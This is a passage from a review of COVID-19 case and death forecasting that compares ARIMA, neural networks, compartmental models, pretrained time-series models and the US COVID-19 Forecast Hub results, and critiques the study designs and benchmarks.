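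ARIMAX did better overall and in quiet periods, while XGBoost did much better during the wave when forecasting 14 and 21 days ahead. Komodromos and colleagues attribute ARIMAX's weaker results during the wave to its assumption that the series is stationary, which a wave violates.

Results from another test period weaken that explanation. When the test included part of the largest wave as well as the last one, ARIMAX had the lower MAPE during waves at all three horizons, for example 33.7% against 39.8% at 21 days. XGBoost had the lower MAE during those waves at 14 and 21 days, so the ranking depended on the error measure. A forecaster also could not simply switch models for each phase, because Komodromos and colleagues dated the waves afterwards.

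The choice of model affected accuracy more than outside data did. For seven-day forecasts, ARIMAX used only case counts and features derived from them, and had a MAPE of 18.9%, 22.7% and 19.6% in the three test periods. XGBoost also used hospital, policy and weather data, but its errors were higher, at 23.0%, 25.9% and 22.8%. Komodromos and colleagues chose the data for both models partly based on test results, so all these errors are probably somewhat too low.

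Mazhar and Ullah (2025) made the longest forecasts in *On the Effectiveness of Data-Driven Models in Forecasting Dynamics*, predicting infections in Afghanistan, Iran and Iraq over 100 days from 23 October 2021 and over 405 days from 1 October 2022. They report that an LSTM was the most accurate in the 100-day test, followed by a convolutional network, and that both were more accurate than their own compartmental model.

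The compartmental model was a weak baseline because its transmission rate stayed constant over the 600 days of training data, unlike the rate in Satwani and Mishra's SEIR model. Mazhar and Ullah also ruled out four standard compartmental models, including SIR and SEIR, because they fitted past data poorly, without testing their forecasts. They included neither ARIMA nor persistence. Their description does not make clear whether the networks received new counts during the 100 days, so it is uncertain how far ahead the LSTM was forecasting.

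### Deaths

Only two of these studies report usable errors in forecasting deaths for each type of model, and their results conflict. In Malaysia, ARIMA was far more accurate than the LSTM. In US states, the LSTM encoder-decoder had a lower error than ST-SuEIR in all three weeks (99 versus 109 deaths, 40 versus 41, and 35 versus 39). The fully connected network had an even lower error in August and September, but its error in July was 257 deaths.

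The American margins are small, and the errors are for running totals. However, the same network beat ST-SuEIR each time, so the result does not depend on picking the best of the six networks afterwards. ST-SuEIR may have forecast deaths poorly because it assumed that the share of removed people who had died changed linearly over time. That share can change abruptly when hospitals improve treatment or the virus reaches a different age group.

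The results for Malaysia and the United States may differ because of the amount of data. Mahmud and colleagues trained an LSTM with 200 units and about 160,000 weights on one 180-day series, while Wang, Maddix and colleagues had series from 50 states. The forecast horizons also differ, since the Malaysian forecasts probably reached one day ahead and the American ones seven.

### Hybrids

Like Prajapati and colleagues' model for India, the Malaysian hybrid adds a neural network's forecast of ARIMA's errors to the ARIMA forecast.

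On 15 September 2021, for example, Malaysia reported about 15,669 cases. ARIMA had forecast 20,717, 5,048 too high. The LSTM's correction of −2,981 lowered this to a hybrid forecast of 17,736, removing 59% of the error.

Over the full 39-day test, the hybrid reduced ARIMA's MAE by only 2% for cases and by less than 0.1% for recoveries. The hybrid would be identical to ARIMA if the LSTM always predicted an error of zero, so these small reductions suggest that the LSTM found almost nothing to correct. Consistent with this, Mahmud and colleagues found no significant correlation between one day's ARIMA error and the next for either series.

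For deaths, the ARIMA errors were strongly correlated from day to day, so an LSTM should have had a pattern to learn. The hybrid's RMSE was 1% lower than ARIMA's, but its MAE was 3% higher. The LSTM's correction apparently reduced some large errors and added many small ones.

Mahmud and colleagues nevertheless report that the hybrid forecast deaths significantly better than ARIMA (Diebold–Mariano statistic 3.1088, p = 0.0209). That statistic gives that p-value if the test used seven daily errors, so the test probably covered only 12–18 September, when ARIMA forecast about 225 deaths every day and the true count was far higher. The differences for cases and recoveries were not significant.

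A hybrid can also combine finished forecasts from different families of models. Wang, Adiga and colleagues pointed out that their ensemble could include SEIR and persistence, but they combined only networks, which left out the best one-week forecasts for US states and for whole countries. Another hybrid, ST-SuEIR, has compartmental equations, but Wang, Maddix and colleagues estimated its parameters with automatic differentiation, the technique that computes the weight adjustments in a neural network.

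### Which results hold up

In the table, which lists the studies by year, "lowest error" refers to the published results, before any correction for the design.

| Study | Target | Horizon | Origins | Persistence baseline | Lowest error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Adiga and colleagues, 2020 | Weekly cases, US states | 1–4 weeks | Up to 14 | Yes | Persistence at 1 week, network ensemble at 2–4 | Ensemble apparently used later weeks |
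| Wang, Maddix and colleagues, 2020 | Cumulative infections and deaths, US states | 7 days | 3 | No | ST-SuEIR for infections, networks for deaths | Few test weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2021 | Daily cases and deaths, five US states | 7 and 28 days | 1 per horizon | No | Not published by model | Tuning on test days |
| Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat, 2024 | Weekly cases, Thailand | 1–8 weeks | 19–26 | No | LSTM | Small lead, no significance test |
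| Mahmud and colleagues, 2025 | Daily cases and deaths, Malaysia | Probably 1 day | Probably 39 | No | Hybrid for cases, ARIMA for deaths (MAE) | Tuning on test scores |
| Kiarie and colleagues, 2025 | Processed case and death series, Kenya | 1 day, probably longer for ARIMA | About 100, probably 1 for ARIMA | No | Random forest | Unequal information |
| Komodromos and colleagues, 2025 | Daily cases, Cyprus | 7–21 days | Many, in three test periods | No | ARIMAX overall (MAPE) | No neural network |
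| Mazhar and Ullah, 2025 | Daily cases, three Asian countries | 100 and 405 days | 1 per horizon | No | LSTM at 100 days | Compartmental model with constant rates |

The one-week result for US states in 2020 comes from the best-designed comparison. The researchers used many forecast origins, gave the persistence baseline no newer data than the other models, and moved all the models forward from one origin to the next together. The comparison covers only one spring and summer, when the networks had very little history to train on, so it is weak evidence about networks trained on two or three years of data.

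The Thai result is the best evidence here that a network can forecast better than both ARIMA and SEIR. The network led at all four horizons, but a lead of two or three percentage points could disappear with different starting weights or in another wave. ST-SuEIR also led for infections in all three test weeks, although only the July gap was large. In Cyprus, ARIMAX led in quiet periods at every horizon in both test periods for which Komodromos and colleagues published this breakdown.

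The Kenyan and Malaysian papers give no sound reason to prefer an LSTM to ARIMA. Mazhar and Ullah's result supports the narrower point that constant transmission rates are unsuitable for forecasts across several waves.

In some of these eight papers, the written conclusions favour neural networks more than the error figures justify. Mahmud and colleagues say the LSTM beat ARIMA, but their results do not show this. Wang, Adiga and colleagues conclude that networks generalise better than SEIR and persistence at high resolution, although their average LSTM had a higher RMSE than persistence at every horizon for both states and counties. The eight papers cannot show whether journals prefer studies in which a new model wins, because that would require a record of unpublished comparisons.

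## Pretrained forecasting models and tests across many datasets

The LSTMs trained on Malaysian or Thai counts learned only from one short series. A pretrained forecasting model is first trained on a large collection of other series, then forecasts the new one with little or no further training. Two such models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, outperformed the others in *EpiCastBench*, the largest comparison in this area to include many COVID-19 series.

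### Forecasting without retraining

Developers pretrain a forecasting model the way they train any other network, except that they use windows from many unrelated series and freeze the weights afterwards. To forecast next week's cases for a new state, a forecaster gives the model that state's recent counts as input. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting, because the model uses the new series' history without re-estimating any parameter.

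TimesFM reads its input in segments, often called patches. A learned layer turns each segment into one vector, and attention then compares the vectors. With 32-day segments, 320 days of counts become 10 vectors, and attention needs 100 comparisons instead of the 102,400 needed with one vector per day. The network forecasts the days after the last segment and can add its forecast to the input to predict further ahead.

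Chronos, the forerunner of Chronos-2, treats a series more like text. It divides the counts by their average, sorts the results into numbered bins and learns to predict the next bin number, as a language model predicts the next word. If a state averages 500 cases a day and reports 760 today, the rescaled count is 1.52, and a bin 0.01 wide covers five cases. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct bin, so it is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 3.00 for a probability of 0.05.

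Binning limits how high a forecast can go. If the top bin stands for 15 times the average and a new outbreak has averaged 20 cases a day so far, the model cannot forecast more than 300 cases a day. The limit rises as higher counts enter the average.

Pretraining helps when a single outbreak provides too little data, because the model learns its weights from a collection of other time series. The version of TimesFM that *Prediction and Causality of functional MRI and synthetic signal* (2025) tested has 200 million parameters, none of which are fitted to the new series. The approach still assumes that the new series resembles something in the collection. Sales and traffic data also have weekly cycles, trends and sudden jumps, but they don't reflect the depletion of susceptible people.

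Pretrained forecasting models work well on general data. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* presents a snapshot of GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of series from many fields, in which each of the three pretrained models listed had a lower error than every statistical or neural baseline listed. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, calls such models a real shift in how people produce forecasts. He also refers readers to a 2024 paper by Christoph Bergmeir whose title describes them as "Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped".

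### The design and ranking of EpiCastBench

Panja and colleagues assembled 40 datasets covering eight diseases, each with 4 to 107 regional series. COVID-19 accounts for 21 of the datasets, 19 of them daily. The team tested 15 models at three horizons, which for daily data were 7, 14 and 30 days. Each model received 24 observations as input and forecast 12 at a time, so a 30-day forecast took three rounds, with the model's earlier forecasts used as input where observations were missing.

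For each dataset, Panja and colleagues ranked the models by MASE, then averaged the ranks over all diseases:

| Model | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.04 | 2.45 | 2.76 |
| TimesFM | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.21 |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) | 5.66 | 6.21 | 7.32 |
| Random forest | 6.04 | 6.28 | 5.89 |
| XGBoost | 6.28 | 5.47 | 6.49 |
| DLinear | 8.79 | 8.31 | 9.11 |
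| LSTM | 9.35 | 9.09 | 8.43 |
| Transformer | 10.22 | 10.31 | 9.63 |
| "Naive" forecast | 10.29 | 10.56 | 10.05 |
| N-BEATS | 11.83 | 11.66 | 11.20 |

A KAN is a neural network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. DLinear splits a series into a moving average and a remainder, and fits a linear formula to each. The two pretrained models performed much better than the rest, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The naive forecast had the highest median error at every horizon, although N-BEATS had a worse average rank.

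### The COVID-19 results by horizon

The next table gives the RMSE for the daily COVID-19 datasets at 7, 14 and 30 days, averaged over each dataset's regions. The month shown is that of the last observation.

| Dataset | Chronos-2 | TimesFM | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Oct 2023 | 4.6 / 5.3 / 8.6 | 4.6 / 5.6 / 9.1 | 7.2 / 7.4 / 8.3 | 13.9 / 15.3 / 15.3 |
| Belgium, Oct 2023 | 4.8 / 5.0 / 7.1 | 4.4 / 4.9 / 7.1 | 4.7 / 6.0 / 14.7 | 9.4 / 6.7 / 8.6 |
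| Brazil, May 2021 | 557 / 675 / 766 | 572 / 656 / 760 | 770 / 794 / 901 | 2,578 / 2,563 / 2,497 |
| Canada, Dec 2020 | 79 / 119 / 186 | 81 / 115 / 178 | 151 / 150 / 194 | 415 / 400 / 361 |
| Chile, Jun 2020 | 3.5 / 4.9 / 4.1 | 6.3 / 6.6 / 4.6 | 8.4 / 6.8 / 6.0 | 2.1 / 5.9 / 7.7 |
| China, Dec 2020 | 1.2 / 1.6 / 2.5 | 1.1 / 2.3 / 2.5 | 1.9 / 2.0 / 2.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 / 2.7 |
| Colombia, Jul 2020 | 66 / 83 / 83 | 67 / 81 / 83 | 81 / 68 / 85 | 156 / 140 / 121 |
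| Czech Republic, May 2024 | 0.9 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 1.8 / 1.3 / 2.0 |
| EU, Oct 2022 | 5,983 / 5,102 / 4,518 | 6,201 / 5,036 / 4,625 | 5,409 / 4,343 / 5,371 | 5,223 / 7,214 / 8,388 |
| Germany, Jan 2023 | 244 / 274 / 1,276 | 144 / 322 / 1,368 | 313 / 988 / 1,724 | 671 / 660 / 1,156 |
| India, Oct 2021 | 529 / 1,374 / 2,548 | 549 / 1,143 / 2,817 | 6,151 / 6,470 / 13,800 | 1.1 million at each |
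| Ireland, Nov 2023 | 3.0 / 3.7 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 3.7 / 3.4 | 2.8 / 3.0 / 3.4 | 3.5 / 3.9 / 4.6 |
| Italy, May 2024 | 1.4 / 1.5 / 1.6 | 1.3 / 1.4 / 1.6 | 1,876 / 1,332 / 1,240 | 5.3 / 9.3 / 29.6 |
| Japan, May 2023 | 123 / 96 / 86 | 116 / 92 / 89 | 124 / 112 / 105 | 220 / 209 / 183 |
| Mexico, Jun 2023 | 4.0 / 6.2 / 15.9 | 4.6 / 6.3 / 15.9 | 10.1 / 12.7 / 42.2 | 30.5 / 32.5 / 33.5 |
| Netherlands, Mar 2023 | 13.9 / 24.2 / 25.9 | 14.4 / 23.2 / 24.5 | 20.5 / 31.9 / 25.1 | 19.8 / 22.4 / 35.1 |
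| Spain, May 2020 | 12.8 / 28.7 / – | 15.2 / 25.6 / – | 30.6 / 61.6 / – | 20.5 / 24.0 / – |
| UK, Aug 2020 | 82 / 55 / 57 | 82 / 57 / 49 | 161 / 206 / 365 | 136 / 154 / 150 |
| US, Mar 2023 | 449 / 804 / 994 | 420 / 827 / 966 | 364 / 893 / 1,075 | 848 / 1,266 / 1,586 |

Spain's series was too short for a 30-day test. India's counts must be running totals rather than daily counts. The LSTM's forecasts for India were close to zero, so its error of 1.1 million is roughly the average true value per region. That average implies a total of 34 million across 31 regions, but the country's daily count peaked at a little over 400,000.

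Counting the datasets in which one model had a lower RMSE than another gives a simpler picture:

| Result | 7 days (19 datasets) | 14 days (19) | 30 days (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretrained model had the lowest error of all 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| TimesFM beat the LSTM | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Random forest beat the LSTM | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| XGBoost beat the LSTM | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| DLinear beat the LSTM | 14 | 12 | 14 |

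By chance, two of 15 models would rank first in only two or three of 19 datasets, so the pretrained models did well. But their lead in RMSE shrank as the forecast horizon grew, although Panja and colleagues write that it is most evident in long-term forecasting. At 30 days, the KAN had the lowest RMSE in five datasets, including those for the United States and Germany. For Germany, its error was 603 cases, less than half that of either pretrained model.

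The pretrained models look stronger on MASE than on RMSE. On MASE, a pretrained model ranked first or tied for first in 16 of 19 datasets at 7 days, 11 of 17 at 14 days and 12 of 16 at 30 days. RMSE depends mainly on large regions and large misses, whereas MASE compares each region's error with that region's past changes. A health ministry worried about its biggest cities therefore has less reason to switch to a pretrained model than the published ranking suggests.

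On the four shortest daily COVID-19 series, where pretraining should help most if it makes up for missing history, a pretrained model had the lowest RMSE in only 4 of 11 tests and the lowest MASE in 6 of the 9 for which Panja and colleagues published it. These series come from Spain (65 days), Chile (97), Colombia (127) and the UK (181). For the seven-day test, a network trained from scratch on Spain's data had only 23 training windows. In Chile's 14-day test, the naive forecast had the lowest RMSE. The pretrained models were often close behind the best model, which made them a safe choice for short series. In Colombia's seven-day test, for example, Chronos-2 had an error of 65.8 cases and the KAN 64.2.

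### A baseline that was not persistence

Panja and colleagues describe their naive forecast as repeating the last observed value (the persistence baseline), but their results suggest they used a different forecast. The Czech series ends in May 2024, when regions were reporting about one case a day or fewer, so persistence should have been off by a few cases at most, yet the published error is more than 200.

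A forecast equal to the average of all past days would produce such an error. When the true counts are near zero, the error of that forecast is nearly the past average itself, which is the total number of past cases divided by the number of training days. Multiplying the error by the training days should then give the same total at every horizon, and it does:

| Horizon | Training days | Mean absolute error | Product |
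|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,535 | 217.164 | 333,347 |
| 14 days | 1,528 | 218.111 | 333,274 |
| 30 days | 1,512 | 220.402 | 333,248 |

The Italian figures follow the same pattern. A "naive" forecast can mean either repeating the last value (persistence) or predicting the historical average, so *Prediction and Causality of functional MRI and synthetic signal* tests TimesFM against both. The two are very different in epidemic data. A four-year average includes every past wave, so it predicts a quiet week in 2024 badly. The naive forecast's poor results in *EpiCastBench* therefore don't show how well persistence would do, which the benchmark seems not to have tested.

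The paper describes its protocol as "fixed-origin" in one place and "rolling-window" in another. The same arithmetic shows that it was fixed-origin, because the products match only if training stopped exactly 7, 14 or 30 days before the end of the series, which gives each horizon a single forecast origin. Many of those origins fall in periods with few cases. In eight of the 19 datasets, at least one pretrained model had a seven-day RMSE below five cases a day. A persistence forecast, or even a forecast of zero, might have done about as well on those datasets.

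Each horizon was tested from only one start date, which also explains why some errors fall as the horizon grows. For the UK, TimesFM's error was 82 cases at 7 days and 49 at 30 days, because the 30-day test started earlier and included days that were easier to forecast.

### Networks that barely trained

The gap between the pretrained models and the LSTM is partly due to how Panja and colleagues trained the LSTM. They trained every network for 50 epochs and left most settings at the software's defaults, and they acknowledge that tuning could improve the results. For Brazil, the LSTM's symmetric percentage error at seven days was 193%, close to the 200% error of a forecast of zero. Brazilian states averaged about 2,400 cases a day, and the LSTM forecast roughly 2% of that.

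The most likely cause is that the network received unscaled counts. The paper explains how the team filled in missing values but does not mention scaling. An LSTM's output weights limit how high it can forecast, and they start small. With Brazil's 380 training windows in batches of 32, 50 epochs allow about 600 updates. If each update moves a weight by about 0.001, a common default, no weight can move by much more than 0.6. A layer of 25 units could then forecast only a few dozen cases a day, even if it had learned the shape of the epidemic well.

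The transformer had a similar problem. In the Czech, Belgian, Irish and Mexican data, its seven-day RMSE was within 3% of the naive forecast's, which suggests that it had learned little beyond the average level of the series. Random forests and XGBoost avoided this problem because they do not need scaled inputs, although both failed badly in the Italian provinces at seven days. The results are good evidence that trees need less care than networks, but we can learn little from them about what a well-trained LSTM can do.

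The benchmark also includes no compartmental or ARIMA models. Panja and colleagues excluded vector autoregression because long runs of zeros made its estimates unstable, but that reason would not rule out an ordinary ARIMA model for each region with regular case reports.

### Pandemic data in the pretraining collection

A pretrained model may already have trained on the counts used to test it, and splitting the test series carefully cannot prevent this leakage. All the daily COVID-19 series in *EpiCastBench* had ended by May 2024, and Chronos-2 appeared in October 2025, so its developers could have trained it on them. Panja and colleagues describe Chronos-2's training data as large-scale synthetic datasets and TimesFM's as a mixture of real and synthetic series. They do not list the series or report checking for overlap with the benchmark.

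Pretraining data can leak information about the test period even if they don't include the COVID-19 series being forecast. Road traffic or web searches from 2020 to 2022 would reflect the timing of lockdowns and waves. A network trained on them would already contain information about late 2020 when it made its forecast for Colombia in July 2020. No forecaster could have used such a network at the time.

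TimesFM's errors are evidence against simple memorisation. It missed Brazil's counts by about 19% on average over seven days, and in Germany's 30-day test it did worse than the poorly trained LSTM. A model that had memorised the counts would have done far better. These errors don't rule out a subtler advantage, such as having learned what COVID-19 waves usually look like.

A cleaner test would use a model whose training data ended before 2020, or outbreaks that began after the model's release. Another option is to pretrain on simulated outbreaks alone, as Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) did in *Mantis*. They compared the resulting model with 48 others on six diseases. Real counts cannot leak directly into simulated training data, though the people who design the simulations may still draw on their knowledge of past epidemics. The approach also combines two of the model families, since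 mechanistic equations produce the examples and a neural network learns from them.

### Evidence from other diseases and benchmarks

*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled test of pretraining, using influenza data. It compares 17 neural forecasters on weekly influenza-like illness in ten US regions, one to four weeks ahead. It also varies the pretraining data, using influenza hospital admissions, COVID-19 deaths, traffic, and M4, a general collection of time series.

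Pretraining helped most with forecasts three and four weeks ahead, especially when the pretraining series came from a process similar to influenza. Forecasting models built on language models did worse than those designed for numbers. Jafari and colleagues suggest that turning counts into word-like tokens loses information about their size and slope. Their own model, which combines several pretrained networks, performed best. Each region had about 20 years of data, so the study does not show how much pretraining would help in the first months of a new disease.

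Researchers have also tested pretrained models on diseases other than COVID-19. In *A comparative study of time series foundation models*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained models TimesFM and Moirai with ARIMA and an LSTM on weekly cases of hand, foot and mouth disease in Korea, Singapore and Chongqing. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues found that five pretrained models made accurate short-term forecasts of influenza, chickenpox, dengue and respiratory syncytial virus. Such diseases return every year, so a statistical model can also learn their cycles. It remains unclear how a pretrained model compares with a well-fitted SARIMA model on daily COVID-19 counts.

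Two other benchmarks address weaknesses in the design of *EpiCastBench*. *IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 10,000 outbreaks of several diseases and scores both single-number forecasts and ranges, so a researcher can test a model on the start of an epidemic thousands of times instead of once at the end of a long series. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) object in *SpatialEpiBench* that splitting a finished series into earlier and later parts, as many studies do, does not reproduce the conditions of real-time forecasting. This objection applies to every COVID-19 result in *EpiCastBench*.

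## Forecasts made in real time

A forecast hub collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so no team can tune its model on the test period. Modelling teams send their predictions to a public archive on a fixed schedule. The archive records when each file arrived, and the organisers score the forecasts after health authorities publish the counts.

*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US hub worked. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it with the CDC in April 2020, and by 3 May 2022 it held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models. Every team had to use the same file format and upload a brief description of its method, but could use any data and code. The organisers added a persistence baseline, with ranges based on past week-to-week changes in the counts, and an ensemble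 that combined the teams' forecasts. The hub stopped accepting submissions on 1 May 2024, and the CDC now coordinates a successor.

### Weekly targets

The Hub's main targets were weekly totals, counted from Sunday to Saturday, so its results bear only indirectly on daily counts. For deaths, a "one week ahead" forecast submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 covered the change in the cumulative total from Saturday 10 October to Saturday 17 October. That week ended 11 days after the first submission day and five days after the last.

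Weekly totals also have no weekday cycle, so a SARIMA model loses much of the advantage its seven-day terms give it on raw daily counts.

The Hub accepted daily forecasts of deaths until July 2020, and its forecasts of hospital admissions were daily. But a median of only 11 models a week forecast hospital admissions, compared with 30 for weekly cases and 37 for weekly deaths.

The Hub accepted only weekly case totals, so some teams summed their daily forecasts before submitting them. *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases* describes one such team's encoder-decoder network, which predicted daily cases and deaths in US counties for the next 30 days. The network forecast cases better than deaths, and its county case forecasts contributed to the ensemble from 4 January 2021.

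### Case forecasts

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021* evaluates 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams submitted between the end of July 2020 and December 2021. About 9.4 million were for counties, 280,000 for states and territories, and 5,000 for the whole country, although the abstract describes them all as state-level. With more than 3,000 counties to cover, the Hub required a median and only three prediction intervals for each case forecast, instead of the 11 intervals it required for deaths.

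The detailed results do not support the abstract's further claim that most case forecasts beat the naive baseline. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline on weighted interval score (WIS) for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. The state result is close to that of Chharia and colleagues, who used a different error measure and found that about two-thirds of the models failed to beat a flat forecast.

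Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. The 95% intervals covered fewer than half of outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week covered fewer than half. Over the whole period, no team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale.

In rising and falling phases, the baseline beat most teams only because its prediction intervals were wider. Suppose a state has just reported 1,000 weekly cases and the next total is 1,500. A team forecasts 1,200, with an 80% interval from 1,150 to 1,250. The baseline forecasts 1,000, with an 80% interval from 500 to 1,500. The team's median is closer to the truth, but its interval misses by 250 cases, so its WIS from that single interval is 273, while the baseline's is lower (better) at 233.

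In September 2021 the Hub limited its main case ensemble to forecasts one week ahead because longer-range ones had been unreliable. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts on 22 December 2021, as Omicron spread. In the last set it posted, the counts for most locations fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon.

Six forecasts beat the baseline for both the states and the country. The table lists each one's method, based on the evaluation and the teams' public descriptions.

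| Forecast | Method |
|---|---|
| LNQ-ens1 | Three machine-learning models, with weights chosen by hand each week |
| COVIDhub-4_week_ensemble | Median of the forecasts submitted to the Hub |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | Epidemic model fitted by regression |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Statistical model of the growth rate |
| Microsoft-DeepSTIA | Neural network that uses data from many regions |
| CU-select | Compartmental model of linked counties |

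LNQ-ens1 had the best results on most measures, followed by the Hub's ensemble. They were the only two forecasts that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory they covered. But LNQ-ens1 stopped in June 2021, so it did not forecast the Delta or Omicron waves. Scoring it against other models on the same weeks reduces the advantage of missing those waves, but doesn't show how it would have done later.

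Combining models did not always work either. The two other ensembles in the comparison are not among the six. One of them, which the Hub weighted toward models with good recent scores, did no better than the simple median.

All three families of model appear in the table, so the results do not show that one is best. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021* draws no conclusion about which modelling approach worked best, because the teams described their methods too briefly and changed them over time. Even for LNQ-ens1, it is unclear whether the models, the data or the weekly manual adjustments explain its performance.

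### Death forecasts

Death forecasts were much more successful. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen of them, including the ensemble, had a better WIS than the baseline. The ensemble ranked first, with an average error 39% below the baseline's.

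Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people who will die in two weeks have often already tested positive. Standard surveillance data contain no similar early signal for cases. All but four of the 28 models used case counts as an input, and the exceptions included the baseline and the ensemble.

The models' advantage over persistence grew with the horizon. One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline's 35.8, and four weeks ahead, 19 scored lower than its 70.1. A model that uses case counts can account for a rise in cases that will lead to more deaths later in the month, while the baseline only repeats last week's deaths.

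Reporting backlogs also made the persistence baseline less accurate. When a state added a large batch of old deaths to one week, the baseline repeated the inflated number in its forecasts for the next four weeks. Most other models had no unusual errors after such weeks, perhaps because their teams had corrected the latest figures or because the models relied less on any single count.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues ranked all the available forecasts by accuracy for each combination of place, week and horizon. The ensemble ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one that finished in the top half more than 75% of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

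Even so, it did badly in some important weeks. Its worst four-week forecasts came from early December 2020, during the winter wave, when 15 of the 26 other models did better. Death forecasts, like the case forecasts, tended to be too low while counts were rising and too high while they were falling.

The archive does not perfectly record what teams had predicted by each deadline. Teams made or changed about 6% of the death submissions more than 24 hours late. They said they were correcting errors in their code and had used only data available before the deadline. Cramer, Ray and colleagues accepted these corrections, which is reasonable but less strict than scoring the original files.

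### Deaths by type of model

The next table groups all 28 models by type, based on their names and the teams' public descriptions. The grouping is approximate because several models mix methods. The number after each name is the model's relative WIS, which is 1 for the baseline and lower for better forecasts.

| Type | Models and relative WIS |
|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | COVIDhub-ensemble 0.61 |
| Compartmental and related epidemic models | UMass-MechBayes 0.63, Karlen-pypm 0.64, OliverWyman-Navigator 0.72, USC-SI_kJalpha 0.75, BPagano-RtDriven 0.77, MOBS-GLEAM_COVID 0.77, IHME-SEIR 0.79, CU-select 0.92, UA-EpiCovDA 0.98, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI 0.99, JHU_IDD-CovidSP 0.99, Covid19Sim-Simulator 1.02, JHUAPL-Bucky 1.05, UCLA-SuEIR 1.37, PSI-DRAFT 1.51 |
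| Statistical and machine-learning models other than neural networks | SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete 0.74, JHU_CSSE-DECOM 0.75, CMU-TimeSeries 0.78, LANL-GrowthRate 0.85, RobertWalraven-ESG 1.13, UMich-RidgeTfReg 1.18, DDS-NBDS 1.25 |
| Neural network | GT-DeepCOVID 0.75 |
| Compartmental model corrected by a neural network | UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM 0.83 |
| Naive forecasts | COVIDhub-baseline 1.00, CEID-Walk 1.00 |
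| One team's combination of several models | epiforecasts-ensemble1 3.17 |

The three best individual models were all compartmental, but so were two of the four worst. Among the compartmental models, UMass-MechBayes had less than half the error of PSI-DRAFT. That difference is far larger than the one between the best compartmental model and the best neural network, so error depended more on the particular model than on its type.

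The SuEIR design performed very differently in two tests. It beat all six neural networks on infections in Wang, Maddix and colleagues' test for July 2020. UCLA-SuEIR, which uses the same design, had 37% higher error than persistence in the Hub's much longer evaluation of deaths, and its 95% intervals covered only 31% of outcomes.

GT-DeepCOVID, the only entry that was mainly a neural network, tied for sixth place. Two of the statistical and machine-learning models, SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete and JHU_CSSE-DECOM, scored almost the same. CMU-TimeSeries, an autoregression that forecast deaths from recent cases and deaths, was close behind. The differences between the network and the autoregression were too small to give either a clear lead. The network had a lower relative WIS (0.75 against 0.78), and the autoregression had a lower relative absolute error (0.80 against 0.82).

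Comparing DeepGLEAM with GLEAM, which is also in the table, roughly tests what a neural network adds to a compartmental model, because DeepGLEAM uses a neural network trained to correct GLEAM's errors. Both had a relative absolute error of 0.78, so the correction did not improve the central forecast. It did widen the prediction intervals, and DeepGLEAM's 95% intervals covered 91% of outcomes, much closer to the target than GLEAM's 71%. But DeepGLEAM's 50% intervals were too wide, covering 70% of outcomes, and its overall WIS was worse than GLEAM's. The comparison is less precise because the two teams did not forecast exactly the same weeks.

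The use of additional data did not distinguish the best models from the rest. Of the seven best individual models, four used information beyond reported cases, hospitalisations and deaths, such as mobility or demographic data, and three did not.

The table includes no ARIMA or LSTM models, so it cannot be used to compare them. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub lists an ARIMA model from Masaryk University, two LSTM models from groups at the University of Colorado Boulder, and ACTS, the transformer that compares regions. Cramer, Ray and colleagues included only models with eligible death forecasts for at least 47 of the 79 weeks, and ACTS had only 15 submissions. The ARIMA model had 134 submissions by March 2024. If the team submitted weekly, it started around September 2021, just before the evaluation period ended.

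Cramer, Ray and colleagues also point out that the Hub did not run experiments in which a team added or removed one feature of a model. A team's ranking therefore reflects its data, skill and manual adjustments as well as its model.

### Combining forecasts

The Hub built its ensemble by averaging the teams' forecasts until late July 2020, when it switched to taking the median. Suppose five teams forecast 800, 950, 1,000, 1,100 and 6,000 deaths. The one extreme forecast raises the average to 1,970, while the median is 1,000. The Hub took the median at every quantile, so each end of the ensemble's ranges was also the median of the teams' values.

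Combining forecasts helps because some of the teams' errors cancel out. If $n$ unbiased forecasts each have an error with standard deviation $s$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has the standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $s=100$ and $\rho=0.5$, a single forecast has a typical error of 100. Averaging four forecasts reduces it to 79, ten to 74 and thirty to 72. Adding more models cannot reduce it below about 71, because they all share the remaining error. The Hub's median follows a slightly different formula, but its gains also shrink as models are added.

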